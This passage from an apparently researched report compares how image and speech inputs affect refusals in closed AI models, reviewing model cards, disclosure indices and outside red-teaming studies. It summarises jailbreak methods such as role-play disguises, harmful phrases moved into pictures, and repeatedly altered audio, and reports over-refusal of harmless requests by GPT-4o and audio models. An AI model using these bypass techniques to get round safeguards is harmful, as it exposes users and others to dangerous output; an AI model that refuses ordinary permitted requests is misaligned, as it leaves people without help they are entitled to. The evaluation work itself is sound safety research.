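Google deserves some credit for publishing the increases. It marked them in red in the table, and it could have hidden the bad news by leaving out the image row.

### The missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, an article for Fortune, wrote that Google had apparently broken several public promises:

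- In July 2023, at the White House, Google agreed to publish reports on major public releases that were more powerful than existing models. The reports were to include safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing.
- After a G7 meeting in Hiroshima in October 2023, it committed to a voluntary code that calls for public reports on advanced systems' capabilities and limitations.
- In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, it promised to be open about its risk assessments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.

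Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune that such failures by major labs were "particularly disappointing" because the companies had volunteered to publish the reports. Google was not the only one; earlier that year, OpenAI had released its Deep Research model weeks before the system card. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, said nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later.

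A Google DeepMind spokesperson first told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release, including with assurance evaluations, and that the documentation was "forthcoming". Google had still not published a card when the article appeared on 9 April.

Google also treated early versions of its models differently from finished ones. It called the March version "Experimental", and Google DeepMind later said in the model card that it publishes one detailed technical report per model family. The report for the 2.5 models would follow once they had moved from the experimental and preview stages to general availability.

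The White House pledge covered public releases, and the public could already use the model, so the "Experimental" label is a weak defence. Google has a better case on timing, because the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote describe what a report should contain but set no deadline. Whether Google broke its word therefore depends on whether a promise to report on a release means publishing the report at the time of release. The critics' reading seems more natural, since people need safety information when they decide whether to use a model.

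When the card appeared, its image results showed a small improvement. In the version of 9 May, the March model's violations were 0.8% lower than those of Gemini 1.5 Pro with images and 7.0% lower with text. Users could not have known this during the delay.

They might not have learned much about images from an earlier card either. Nolan and Kahn describe no promise to report separate results for each type of input, so Google could have kept all the promises they describe by publishing a card on time, even without image results.

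### Tests that change between reports

Readers can't track image safety over several years because developers keep changing their tests. Google DeepMind itself warns that results are "not directly comparable" with earlier ones, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the same image test throughout that time.

Wan and colleagues found a similar problem in companies' disclosures more generally. Some companies had stopped publishing information they had disclosed in earlier years.

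Google DeepMind replies that it changes its tests to improve them, by refining the automated grader to reduce both false positives and false negatives and by updating the prompts to keep them balanced. These are good reasons, and a test that never changes eventually stops being useful because every new model scores close to the maximum. Google presumably also runs the new test on the older model, which would make the comparison within each card fair.

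Readers cannot reliably compare one card with the next when the test has changed between them. Suppose a model breaks policy on 10% of the prompts in an old test and 16% in a new, harder one, and its successor breaks policy on 15% of the prompts in the new test. A reader who sees only the 10% and the 15% would conclude that safety had worsened, although the successor did one point better than the older model on the new test. The developer could prevent this mistake by publishing the older model's rate on both tests.

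The critics' own measurements have the same weakness. The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the method changed. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and deliberately made several stricter. They also added companies that did not submit reports of their own. Some companies did, however, stop publishing information they had previously disclosed.

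### What the indices leave out

Neither the transparency index nor the safety index has a separate score for image or voice safety. None of the 100 indicators that Wan and colleagues used covers safety results by type of input. The types of input a model accepts count only towards an indicator for basic facts, such as size and architecture. OpenAI's entry is for o3, which does not take in speech, so its score does not cover the voice results for GPT-4o.

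The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, none of which is specific to images or speech. The grades also reflect matters largely unrelated to refusals, such as military use of AI and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk indicators met (Wan and colleagues, 2025) | 60% | 20% | 60% |
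| Mitigation indicators met (Wan and colleagues, 2025) | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Risk assessment grade (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms grade (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) | B- | C | C |
| Overall grade (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) | C+ | C | C |

These rankings are a poor guide to what a company discloses about images. Google did worst of the three on risk disclosure, yet it published an image figure for each of its main Gemini 2.5 models. Anthropic did much better, but its Claude 4 card has no separate image score.

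The grades for risk assessment were higher in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which gave Anthropic and OpenAI a B each. The indicators in that category concern dangerous capabilities, outside testing and rewards for reporting flaws, so the change in grades is not evidence of how thoroughly either company tested images.

An index could still improve disclosure if it scored companies on the right figures. When Wan and colleagues sent companies their draft scores, the companies clarified or updated their disclosures on an average of about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by nearly 10 points. An indicator for refusal rates by type of input might persuade some developers to publish them, though the effect on the largest companies might be modest. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to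 earn a high one.

### State disclosure laws

Google's promises in 2023 and 2024 were voluntary, and companies have since weakened other voluntary promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is eroding before governments have established a lasting replacement. The Future of Life Institute criticises companies most for retreating from promises to pause development, not from promises to publish test results.

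Three US states now have laws on AI safety disclosure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Their main disclosure requirements cover serious incidents and safety frameworks, the documents in which a company explains how it manages severe risks. The New York law, for example, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the news site The Paypers. A developer could meet both requirements without publishing a refusal rate for images or speech, so these laws do not appear to require results by type of input.

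The Illinois law will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor with access to private prompts and unpublished violation rates could check figures that the public can't. It is uncertain whether the audits will cover tests of image and speech inputs.

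## Do outside tests find that images weaken refusals in closed models?

Outside researchers can't rerun the developers' private tests, but they can send their own prompts to the same models. Their results conflict and don't support a general claim that images weaken refusals in closed models. Adding images made Gemini 2.5 Flash much less likely to refuse, but GPT-4o handled plain questions equally safely with and without them. In a test of disguised requests, GPT-4o gave far fewer harmful answers with images than without.

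### The 726-prompt study

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2025) is a study by researchers at Appen, a company that provides data and human grading for AI. Twenty-six red teamers wrote 726 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Half used only text and half combined text with an image. The prompts concerned illegal activity (334), unethical behaviour (256) and disinformation (136).

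In May and June 2025, the team sent every prompt to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus and Mistral's open model Pixtral 12B. Seventeen annotators then rated the 2,904 answers on a scale from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had answered or whether the prompt had included an image.

Of the ratings for text-only prompts, 35% were above the lowest level, compared with 31% of those for prompts with images. The team had expected images to make the prompts more effective.

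| | Any harm, with images | Any harm, text only | Moderate harm or worse, with images | Moderate harm or worse, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.4% | 30.1% | 6.2% | 24.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.0% | 14.3% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Pixtral 12B | 61.2% | 63.6% | 51.8% | 54.9% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 45.4% | 31.9% | 36.0% | 25.7% |

With both inputs combined, the rates of any harm were 19% for GPT-4o, 11% for Claude, 62% for Pixtral and 39% for Qwen. Ford and colleagues describe these rates as the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful response, but the figures match the share of individual ratings above 1. That share includes answers rated "mildly harmful", which the scale defines as having a negligible impact. The last two columns leave those answers out, which lowers every rate but does not change which input was more harmful for any model.

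The unexpected average depends entirely on GPT-4o. The other three models average 37.9% with images and 36.6% with text alone, which would make images very slightly more effective. It is more accurate to say that two closed models did better with images, one commercial model did worse and an open model hardly changed.

### How closely the pairs matched

Each image prompt had a text-only partner that used the same strategy, such as role play or an instruction not to refuse. This makes the study closer to a matched comparison than anything OpenAI, Google or Anthropic published for images. But in 211 of the 363 image prompts, the harmful words were typed and the image was harmless. Another 89 put the text inside the image, and 63 combined a harmful image with harmless text. Most pairs therefore tested whether adding a harmless picture to a harmful typed request changes the answer, not whether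 the model recognises harm in a picture.

Some of the pairs also differ in ways that could affect refusals. In one pair, which asks for a pop star's home address, the typed version names the singer and the image version refers to "the person in this picture". A model trained not to identify people in photographs might refuse the image version for that reason alone, and this would appear in the results as better resistance to harmful requests.

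In another pair, the user asks for detailed information about a drug product. The image shows the product, but the typed version never names it, so a model given only the text has less information. This difference would tend to make images look more dangerous. There are too few published examples to tell which kind of mismatch was more common.

Red teamers could also revise and resubmit a prompt after a model refused. If they did this more often for one half of the prompts, that half would have become more effective for reasons unrelated to images.

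### Refusals and harmless answers shared a rating

Annotators gave every harmless answer the lowest rating, whether the model had refused, given useful safe advice or misunderstood the picture. They separately flagged "default refusals", in which the model declined to engage at all, but the 2025 harm rates don't use those flags.

The same team published the missing counts in a 2026 follow-up. GPT-4o was safer with images largely because it refused much more often. Default refusals made up 62.8% of its ratings. By the team's statistical estimate, it gave a default refusal about 83% of the time with images and 40% of the time with text alone.

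Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly engaged with the prompts and still gave few harmful answers. Default refusals made up 12.9% of its ratings, about a fifth of GPT-4o's share. These counts don't support the team's explanation that Claude's harm rates were low because it refused often.

GPT-4o's pattern also fits OpenAI's own tests, in which the model refused harmless requests much more often when they included images. Ford and colleagues included no harmless prompts, so their study can't show whether GPT-4o recognised more harmful requests when they came with images or became more reluctant to answer anything.

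### What an empty picture can do

Tests on open models may explain such reluctance. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and to 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky. None of the requests mentioned an image. The researchers tested 17 open models, some with reasoning both on and off, which made 22 settings in total.

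They used two measures from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, then:

separation = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0. Separation is larger when a model better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and the threshold is lower when it refuses more of both.

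The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in ten and looser in seven. Ordinary photographs had much the same effect, but adding neutral text of the same length mostly did not. Wherever refusals of both harmless and harmful requests clearly changed, both rose or both fell.

This contradicts Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends mainly on the typed request, not the image. The two results may be easier to reconcile than they seem, because Li and colleagues used plainly harmful requests. Five of their ten models refused more than 90% of these requests under every image condition, which left little room for an image to increase refusals.

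Zhang and colleagues did not test closed models, so their results can't establish why GPT-4o refused more with images. But if any image makes GPT-4o stricter, as it does some other models, that would explain its low harm rate on the 211 prompts whose harmful words were typed.

Pixtral 12B, the only model in both studies, shows that results from one test may not hold in another. Adding a blank image cut its refusals of harmful requests from 48.2% to 23.8%, but in the study by Ford and colleagues its harm rate was about the same with and without images. Images may have made little difference in that study because its disguised text prompts already worked so often on Pixtral.

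### The same prompts on newer models

In the 2026 follow-up, the Appen team sent the same 726 prompts to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Twelve annotators gave 34,848 ratings. The table shows the share of ratings above the lowest level.

| | Older model, with images | Older model, text only | Newer model, with images | Newer model, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then GPT-5 | 9% | 30% | 27% | 26% |
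| Claude Sonnet 3.5, then 4.5 | 5% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| Pixtral 12B, then Pixtral Large | 61% | 63% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus, then Qwen Omni | 47% | 31% | 35% | 33% |

Images no longer gave the two closed American models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an advantage. Both were about as likely to give a harmful answer with images as without. With 363 pairs, the test could have missed a true difference of around six points in either direction.

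The follow-up's rates for some of the older models differ by a percentage point or two from those the team published in 2025. Its main text also gives GPT-4o rates of 6.7% with images and 4.3% with text, which conflict with its table. The rating counts from 2025 support the table.

The team interprets the higher overall rates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a decline in safety. This is doubtful for GPT-5, because most of its harmful ratings were for mild harm. With both inputs combined, the rate of moderate or worse harm fell from 15.2% for GPT-4o to 12.7% for GPT-5, and the share of ratings at the most severe level fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. But for Claude, the rate of moderate or worse harm rose from 5.7% to 8.2%.

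GPT-5's default refusals fell to 0.4% of its ratings. This fits OpenAI's switch from outright refusals to safe-completions. A careful general answer gives an annotator more to object to than a one-line refusal, which could explain many of the "mildly harmful" ratings. The follow-up also seems to have used entirely new annotators, who may have been stricter about small harms than the first group.

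These problems affect the comparison between inputs less, because the same annotators rated each model's responses to both kinds of input. GPT-4o probably appeared strong with images because it was extremely cautious, and this apparent strength disappeared once OpenAI trained that caution away.

### Plain questions about a picture

Most people don't disguise their requests as role play, and *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when someone simply asks a chatbot about something they can see. Its 400 prompts cover 40 kinds of hazard, and each becomes dangerous only when the model combines the text with the picture. One prompt pairs "I am going to eat this" with a picture of dishwasher tablets. The matching text-only prompts name the object or person instead of showing it.

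Two people graded each answer by hand, and experts settled disagreements. An answer counted as unsafe only if it encouraged the dangerous activity or helped with it. GPT-4o gave four unsafe answers to the 400 prompts with images (1.0%), Gemini 1.5 Pro gave one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave none.

Only GPT-4o and one open model also received the typed versions. GPT-4o again gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the prompts. Assuming the two sets of answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±1.4 percentage points. This is strong evidence against a large gap for GPT-4o on simple questions.

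Röttger and colleagues also separated answers that recognised the danger from those that were "safe by accident", usually because the model had misunderstood the prompt. GPT-4o's answers were safe by accident 5.5% of the time with images and 0.5% with text. With better vision, some of those answers might have become either proper warnings or unsafe advice. Even if all the extra accidentally safe answers with images had become unsafe, GPT-4o's gap between images and text would have been about five points.

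Röttger and colleagues cautioned that models that pass their test may still fail on harder prompts. Ford and colleagues' results support this for text, where GPT-4o's harm rate was 30%.

### Gemini's weakness when a request is split

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that images weaken refusals in a closed model. The researchers converted each of 972 harmful requests into 24 forms using text, images, video and audio. In the image-and-text forms, they moved the harmful phrase into a picture and typed an instruction that referred to it. The picture showed the phrase as a generated scene, as written words or as both. The results below are averages across these three versions.

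The researchers counted only cases where the model could describe the input correctly when asked a separate, harmless question about it. This removes most of the accidental safety that Röttger and colleagues found. The requests behind each percentage are therefore not exactly the same, because a model may understand a request in one form and not in another.

| | Text only | Image only | Image with text |
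|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, harmful answers | 4.2% | 0.9% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, refusals | 65.7% | 80.1% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, harmful answers | 4.2% | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, refusals | 58.6% | 82.7% | 50.7% |

When a request was split between a picture and typed text, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 24 percentage points less often than when the request was all text, and its rate of harmful answers more than quadrupled. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused about eight points less often, but its rate of harmful answers rose only slightly.

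In the image-only tests, the entire request appeared as writing in the picture, and both models refused it more often than typed text. Gemini could evidently read a request in an image and refuse it. Flash's weakness appeared when it had to combine a picture with typed words, which is also where Google had found text-only safety training "ineffective" for Gemini 1.0.

These results support Google's own finding that images had a higher violation rate than other inputs in its held-out tests of Gemini 2.5. They also suggest that Google's combined summary of Pro and Flash could have hidden a large difference between the two models.

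In the 2026 version of the study, Pan and colleagues added Gemini 3 Pro. It gave harmful answers to 6.8% of requests that used a single type of input, compared with 7.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When requests combined text with one other type of input, the rate was 19.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 9.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These averages include video and audio as well as images. Google had also reported more image violations for Gemini 3 Pro than for 2.5 Pro.

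### Why the results differ

The results probably depend most on how the testers wrote the prompts. A model can look much safer when requests began as text than when they relied on a picture from the start. In *HarmBench* (2024), a set of tests for harmful behaviour, GPT-4V complied with 0.5% of text requests shown as pictures but 16.4% of requests written for a particular image. OpenAI's early image tests mostly started from text, so they may have missed the harder cases.

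Outside testers found that GPT-4V rarely gave harmful answers to text requests shown as images. *HarmBench* reported a rate of 0.5%, and *Red Teaming GPT-4V* (2024) reported 0.07% or 8.73%, depending on the grader. The testers evaluated the whole system, so they could not tell how much OpenAI's filter contributed to these results.

The results could also depend on how testers reach a model. Ford, Röttger, Pan and their colleagues all used programming interfaces, which developers use to build their own products on a model. The companies' own apps may add other instructions and filters, so a gap found through an interface may be smaller or absent in the app. The interface itself may also apply some filters.

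Results also go out of date quickly. GPT-4o's large difference between inputs was gone in GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor on combined inputs. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether safety has kept up with capability, partly because testing is fragmented.

The choice of grader can change a result by more than the difference a study is trying to measure. In *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter, classified 0.07% of GPT-4V's answers as harmful, while a check for typical refusal phrases counted 8.73% of the same answers as successful attacks. The phrase check counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless or nonsensical.

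More capable graders also make many mistakes. Röttger and colleagues had eight automated systems judge the 4,000 answers that people had already graded. GPT-4o flagged 91% of the unsafe answers, but only 19% of all the answers it flagged were unsafe. It therefore flagged nearly five times as many answers as were unsafe (0.91 / 0.19). Gemini 1.5 Pro did best overall, but it was wrong about 47% of the answers it flagged.

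Pan and colleagues relied on automated grading, so their absolute rates are somewhat uncertain. They used a single model to judge the answers in the first version of their study and a vote among five models in the 2026 version. One of the five was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also being tested. Flash's average rate of harmful answers on two-part inputs rose from about 19% to 25.6% between versions, probably because of the new graders. Still, grading errors would have to be much more common for images than for text to explain the whole 15-point difference they found for Flash.

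The high rate of false alarms that Röttger and colleagues found also somewhat supports Google's explanation that many of the apparent safety losses in its 2025 scores came from grading errors.

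## Do outside tests find that speech weakens refusals in closed models?

For plain harmful requests in clear speech, outside tests mostly support OpenAI's claim that refusals carry over from text. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers slightly more often to spoken requests than to written ones, while Gemini 3 Pro refused spoken requests more often than typed ones. The results are worse for requests involving private information and for deliberately hostile prompts. Outside tests have largely not measured the effects of the noise and interruptions that OpenAI warned about.

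### The first tests went through a transcriber

In May 2024, Shen, Wu and colleagues used a laptop to play 30 forbidden questions in synthesised speech to the ChatGPT phone app (*Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, 2024). Two of the researchers judged the responses and found that ChatGPT had answered seven of the 30 questions (23.3%). The researchers did not type the same questions for comparison.

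GPT-4o was almost certainly receiving transcribed text in these tests, although Shen and colleagues assumed it was processing the audio directly. OpenAI had announced that ability but did not begin releasing Advanced Voice Mode until the end of July. Before then, the app transcribed speech and passed the text to the model. Three different synthetic voices also produced identical rates on all six topics, which is consistent with transcription.

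A month later, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o*, compared typed and spoken versions of 40 harmful requests, ten from each of four categories. Judging the answers by hand, they found two unsafe answers to typed requests and none to spoken ones. OpenAI did not yet offer developers an audio interface, so the researchers also used the phone app and were probably testing the transcriber too. The sample was also small, so the true rate of unsafe answers to spoken requests could be as high as about 9%.

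Neither test is good evidence about a model that processes audio directly. They mainly show how much the choice of questions affects the results, because the same app answered 23% of one set and none of the other.

### Plain requests in clear speech

Later researchers could send recordings to GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the December 2024 preview of GPT-4o Audio and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 246 harmful requests. They gave each model the requests as text and as synthetic speech in a neutral American voice. Another version of GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as unsafe.

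| Unsafe answers | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.1% | 5.7% |

These percentages correspond to two and eight unsafe answers for GPT-4o, and 10 and 14 for Gemini. GPT-4o's increase of about 2.4 percentage points is close to the two-point difference in the main text of OpenAI's card, although the prompts were different.

Chance could explain either increase. A difference as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 3% of the time if both requests that failed in text also failed in speech, and about 11% of the time if neither did. Gemini's increase is not statistically significant in either case.

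The typed test also had a flaw. GPT-4o Audio required a recording with every request, so Peng and colleagues attached one second of silence to the typed ones. Zhang and colleagues had found that a blank image changes how readily many open models refuse. A silent recording might have a similar effect, so GPT-4o's typed score may differ from what text alone would have produced.

Still, the test could detect a large drop in refusals. LLaMA-Omni, an open model, gave unsafe answers to 9.6% of typed requests and 58.9% of spoken ones. GPT-4o and Gemini showed no similar increase.

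Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *VoxSafeBench*. They presented plainly harmful requests in English and Chinese as text, as clean synthetic speech, and as speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and background sounds. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from China, graded the answers. The refusal rates below include answers that redirected the user to safe help.

| Refusals | Typed | Clean speech | Varied speech |
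|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio, English | not tested | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4o Audio, Chinese | not tested | 97.2% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, English | 89.3% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Chinese | 89.1% | 88.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, English | 82.5% | 92.1% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Chinese | 90.5% | 93.5% | 91.0% |

GPT-4o Audio has no typed scores because it did not accept text alone. It refused about 97% of English requests in clean speech, so its refusal rate for typed requests could have been at most about three percentage points higher.

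Gemini 3 Pro refused English requests nearly ten percentage points more often when they were spoken than when they were written. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, since the margin of error would be about three points even with only 1,000 requests in each form. The model may give shorter answers to speech. Wang and colleagues noticed that, with hostile prompts, models wrote longer and more detailed unsafe answers to text and more often gave short refusals to speech. The same tendency could raise the refusal rate for plain spoken requests without the model being any better at recognising harm.

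In other tests, closed models also usually refused plain spoken requests, at least for obvious crimes. *AudioTrust* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's audio interface almost never helped with illegal activities. In its held-out tests, Google reported a higher violation rate for images but not for audio.

But an average can hide large differences between types of harm. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's rate of unsafe answers to spoken requests was 28.2 points lower than its average when the harm was physical and 17.2 points higher when it was psychological. That spread is much wider than any difference between typed and spoken requests in the table.

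### Private information is an exception

Apart from some results on hostile prompts, the largest gap between text and speech refusal rates in a closed model was on requests involving private information. Wang and colleagues asked models to repeat, format, check or save credentials such as account numbers and passwords. Gemini 3 Pro refused 75.9% of these requests when they were typed, but only 21.1% in clean speech and 16.2% in varied speech. Gemini 3 Flash's refusal rate fell from 31.5% in text to about 2% in speech.

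These refusals are not always desirable. A user who reads out their own account number and asks an assistant to save it may have a good reason. The researchers' rule that a model should never repeat a credential may also differ from Google's policy.

The result is harder to dismiss for requests to help spread confidential information about matters such as health and relationships. Gemini 3 Pro refused 91.5% of these requests in text and 61.7% in clean speech. Most of the decline came from Chinese, in which the share of answers that disclosed the information rose from 13.5% to 60.5%, compared with a rise from 2.5% to 14.4% in English.

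In speech, the same model thus became more likely to refuse plainly harmful requests and less likely to protect private information. Refusals may carry over to speech best for the crimes and violence that developers focus on in safety training, although Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. None of the high-severity categories OpenAI reported concerns privacy, so its good scores on spoken requests may not extend to privacy.

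### Accents, emotion and noise

Peng and colleagues repeated their test with male and female voices, British, Indian and Australian accents, and three other speech synthesisers. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 3.3% to 4.1% of requests, almost the same as with the original voice. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate varied more, from 4.1% to 8.1%.

The researchers also had six people record all 246 requests. With these recordings, the unsafe rate was 3.2% for GPT-4o and 5.3% for Gemini, so synthetic speech had not made either model look safer than it was with human voices. These results support OpenAI's finding that the speaker's voice made no difference to GPT-4o's safety in English.

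The evidence is less favourable in other languages. Across nine of them, GPT-4o's unsafe rate ranged from 1.2% to 7.7% and Gemini's from 0.4% to 12.6%. Both models did worst in Arabic. The researchers did not test the translated requests as text, so the higher rates could come from the language rather than the speech.

Wang and colleagues compared clean and varied speech within each language. In English, varied speech changed refusal rates by less than one percentage point for all three closed models. In Chinese, it lowered them by 2.5 to 3.4 points, and the share of requests that GPT-4o failed to refuse nearly doubled, from 2.8% to 5.3%.

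Noise is harder to assess because the varied speech was still fairly clear. Only 30% of the recordings had background noise or music, mixed in at 40% of the speaker's amplitude. The researchers also discarded synthetic clips if transcription software got more than 5% of the words wrong. This kept the requests' meaning intact but removed some of the speech that models might find hardest. The filter affected accents unevenly, discarding 9.2% of clips in African English and 6.8% in Indian English.

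Peng and colleagues came closer to testing noise by making 18 altered versions of each recording, some with crowd or machine noise and others with changes in speed or pitch. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.3% to 5.7% for GPT-4o and from 5.7% to 9.3% for Gemini. These increases are consistent with OpenAI's warning that noise and poor audio can weaken safety. But if a recording counted as unsafe when any one of its 18 versions drew an unsafe answer, the extra attempts alone could explain the increases.

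Mishearing may be one way that noise weakens refusals. *AHELM* (2025), which compared 14 audio models with simple transcription pipelines, reports that dedicated transcription software handled background noise better than models that take in audio directly. A model that misses the one alarming word in a request has less reason to refuse it, though it may also be unable to answer usefully.

OpenAI's claim holds reasonably well for varied voices in English. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues interrupted a model while it was speaking, so their tests do not establish whether the claim holds in a noisy room where people talk over the assistant.

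*AudioTrust* warns that comparing emotional speech with plain text may be unfair, because a transcript of an angry request leaves out the anger. A model might be right to refuse the spoken version and answer the typed one.

### When the voice changes what is safe

Some requests are safe or unsafe depending on who is speaking. Wang and colleagues used a synthetic child's voice to ask questions such as how to use a power drill, and checked whether the model took the speaker's age into account. Gemini 3 Pro did so for 39.5% of these requests. When the researchers instead gave it the transcript and wrote that the speaker was a child, the figure rose to 85.0%.

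Gemini could usually tell when a speaker was a child, correctly identifying 83.1% of the children's voices when asked directly. GPT-4o identified 57.5% but answered all the children's requests as it would an adult's. Both models had been told that the speaker's identity might matter, so they might do even worse without that instruction.

This is consistent with OpenAI's claim of transfer, which covered typed requests read aloud, where the wording alone makes the request harmful. But it means that a model can pass OpenAI's test and still fail to detect a risk in speech that it would have detected in writing.

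The same study partly tests GPT-4o's training not to make ungrounded guesses about speakers. The training appears to have worked, but very unevenly. Given real voice clips, GPT-4o refused 98.0% of requests to guess the speaker's income and 91.9% of those about weight, but only 10.6% of those about health. Across five traits, it refused 44.7% of requests, compared with 4.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Hostile prompts and altered audio

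OpenAI's claim is weakest for prompts designed to get around refusals. Peng and colleagues tested four sets of hostile text prompts in typed and spoken form. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers was higher for speech in all four, by four to 23 percentage points. On the set with the largest gap, the rate rose from 2.0% for typed prompts to 24.8% for spoken ones.

Gemini 2.0 Flash also did worse with speech in all four sets, by between six and 66 points. The largest difference looks doubtful. It came almost entirely from one of three versions of the prompts, which succeeded 65.9% of the time, while the other two succeeded about 1% or less. The researchers noticed that Gemini sometimes agreed to help but provided nothing further, which a grader could mistake for an unsafe answer.

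Wang and colleagues found, by contrast, that newer Gemini models refused single hostile prompts in English more often in speech than in text. Gemini 3 Flash refused 47.7% of the spoken prompts and 17.4% of the written ones, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 29.4% and 24.3%. In longer hostile conversations, Gemini 3 Pro's refusal rate was about 10% in both forms. GPT-4o, again tested only in speech, refused 20.2% of the single prompts and had a refusal rate of 9.2% in the longer conversations.

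The way researchers collect such prompts can make one kind of input look safer. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Jailbreak*, built a set of 1,495 spoken prompts, keeping only those whose typed versions had already got past ChatGPT's safeguards. This would tend to make speech look safer than text in any comparison using that set. Similar selection might also have affected the Gemini 3 results, since Wang and colleagues adapted prompts from earlier collections of text attacks. But Peng and colleagues also started from text attacks and found speech less safe, so selection can't be the whole explanation.

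Deliberately altered audio produced much higher rates of unsafe answers. When Peng and colleagues tried up to 600 altered recordings of each request, GPT-4o eventually gave an unsafe answer to 65.4% of requests and Gemini to 97.6%. These rates depend on the number of attempts as well as on how vulnerable each model is. If every recording had the same independent chance of success, a chance of just under 0.2% would produce GPT-4o's result.

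The high rates matter to a developer trying to stop determined attackers, who can keep trying. But they don't show whether the models refuse less often in speech than in text, because the researchers made no equally persistent attempt with altered text.

### Harmless requests

Outside researchers have paid less attention to whether speech makes closed models refuse too often. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests audio models on harmless spoken requests that sound harmful. Adding a written description of the background reduced wrongful refusals, including for a Gemini 2 model. This suggests the models were reacting to alarming words and not using the context enough. Instructions that emphasised safety generally raised refusal rates.

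In *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*, GPT-4o got almost no correct answers on certain tasks that other models handled well, partly because it often declined harmless questions about sounds.

Over-refusal does not seem to be a serious problem on ordinary spoken questions. Peng and colleagues gave the models 455 spoken multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, and GPT-4o answered 88.6% correctly and Gemini 2.0 Flash 87.0%. But those questions were not close to anything a policy forbids.

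None of these tests compared the same borderline harmless requests in text and speech, as OpenAI's did, so Gemini 3 Pro's higher refusal rate for speech is hard to interpret. The model may have detected more of the harmful requests, or it may have refused more spoken requests of every kind.

### What a decisive test would look like

The matched tests of Gemini skip the 2.5 models, for which Google gave its most detailed comparison of inputs. Peng and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 3. *AudioTrust* includes Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, but the warning about lost emotion applies to those results. None of these studies tested GPT-Live-1, which has since succeeded Advanced Voice Mode.

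A decisive test would send the same harmful and borderline harmless requests to one fixed version of a model, first as text and then as clean recordings of real people. The model would always answer in writing, because spoken answers may be shorter and so look safer. The tester would then repeat the recordings with measured levels of noise and echo, and interrupt the model at set points in longer conversations. Results for each request would show how many the model handled correctly in text but not in speech. Separate scores for each language and type of harm would reveal weaknesses that a good average could hide, such as Gemini's with private information.

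The developer would need to run the test with and without its filters. It would also help to have the model transcribe each recording, then submit the transcript as a typed request. If the model refused the transcript but answered the recording, the weakness would be in how it responds to speech. If it answered both but refused the original text, it probably misrecognized the words in the recording.

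## Do closed models lose refusals as open adapter models do?

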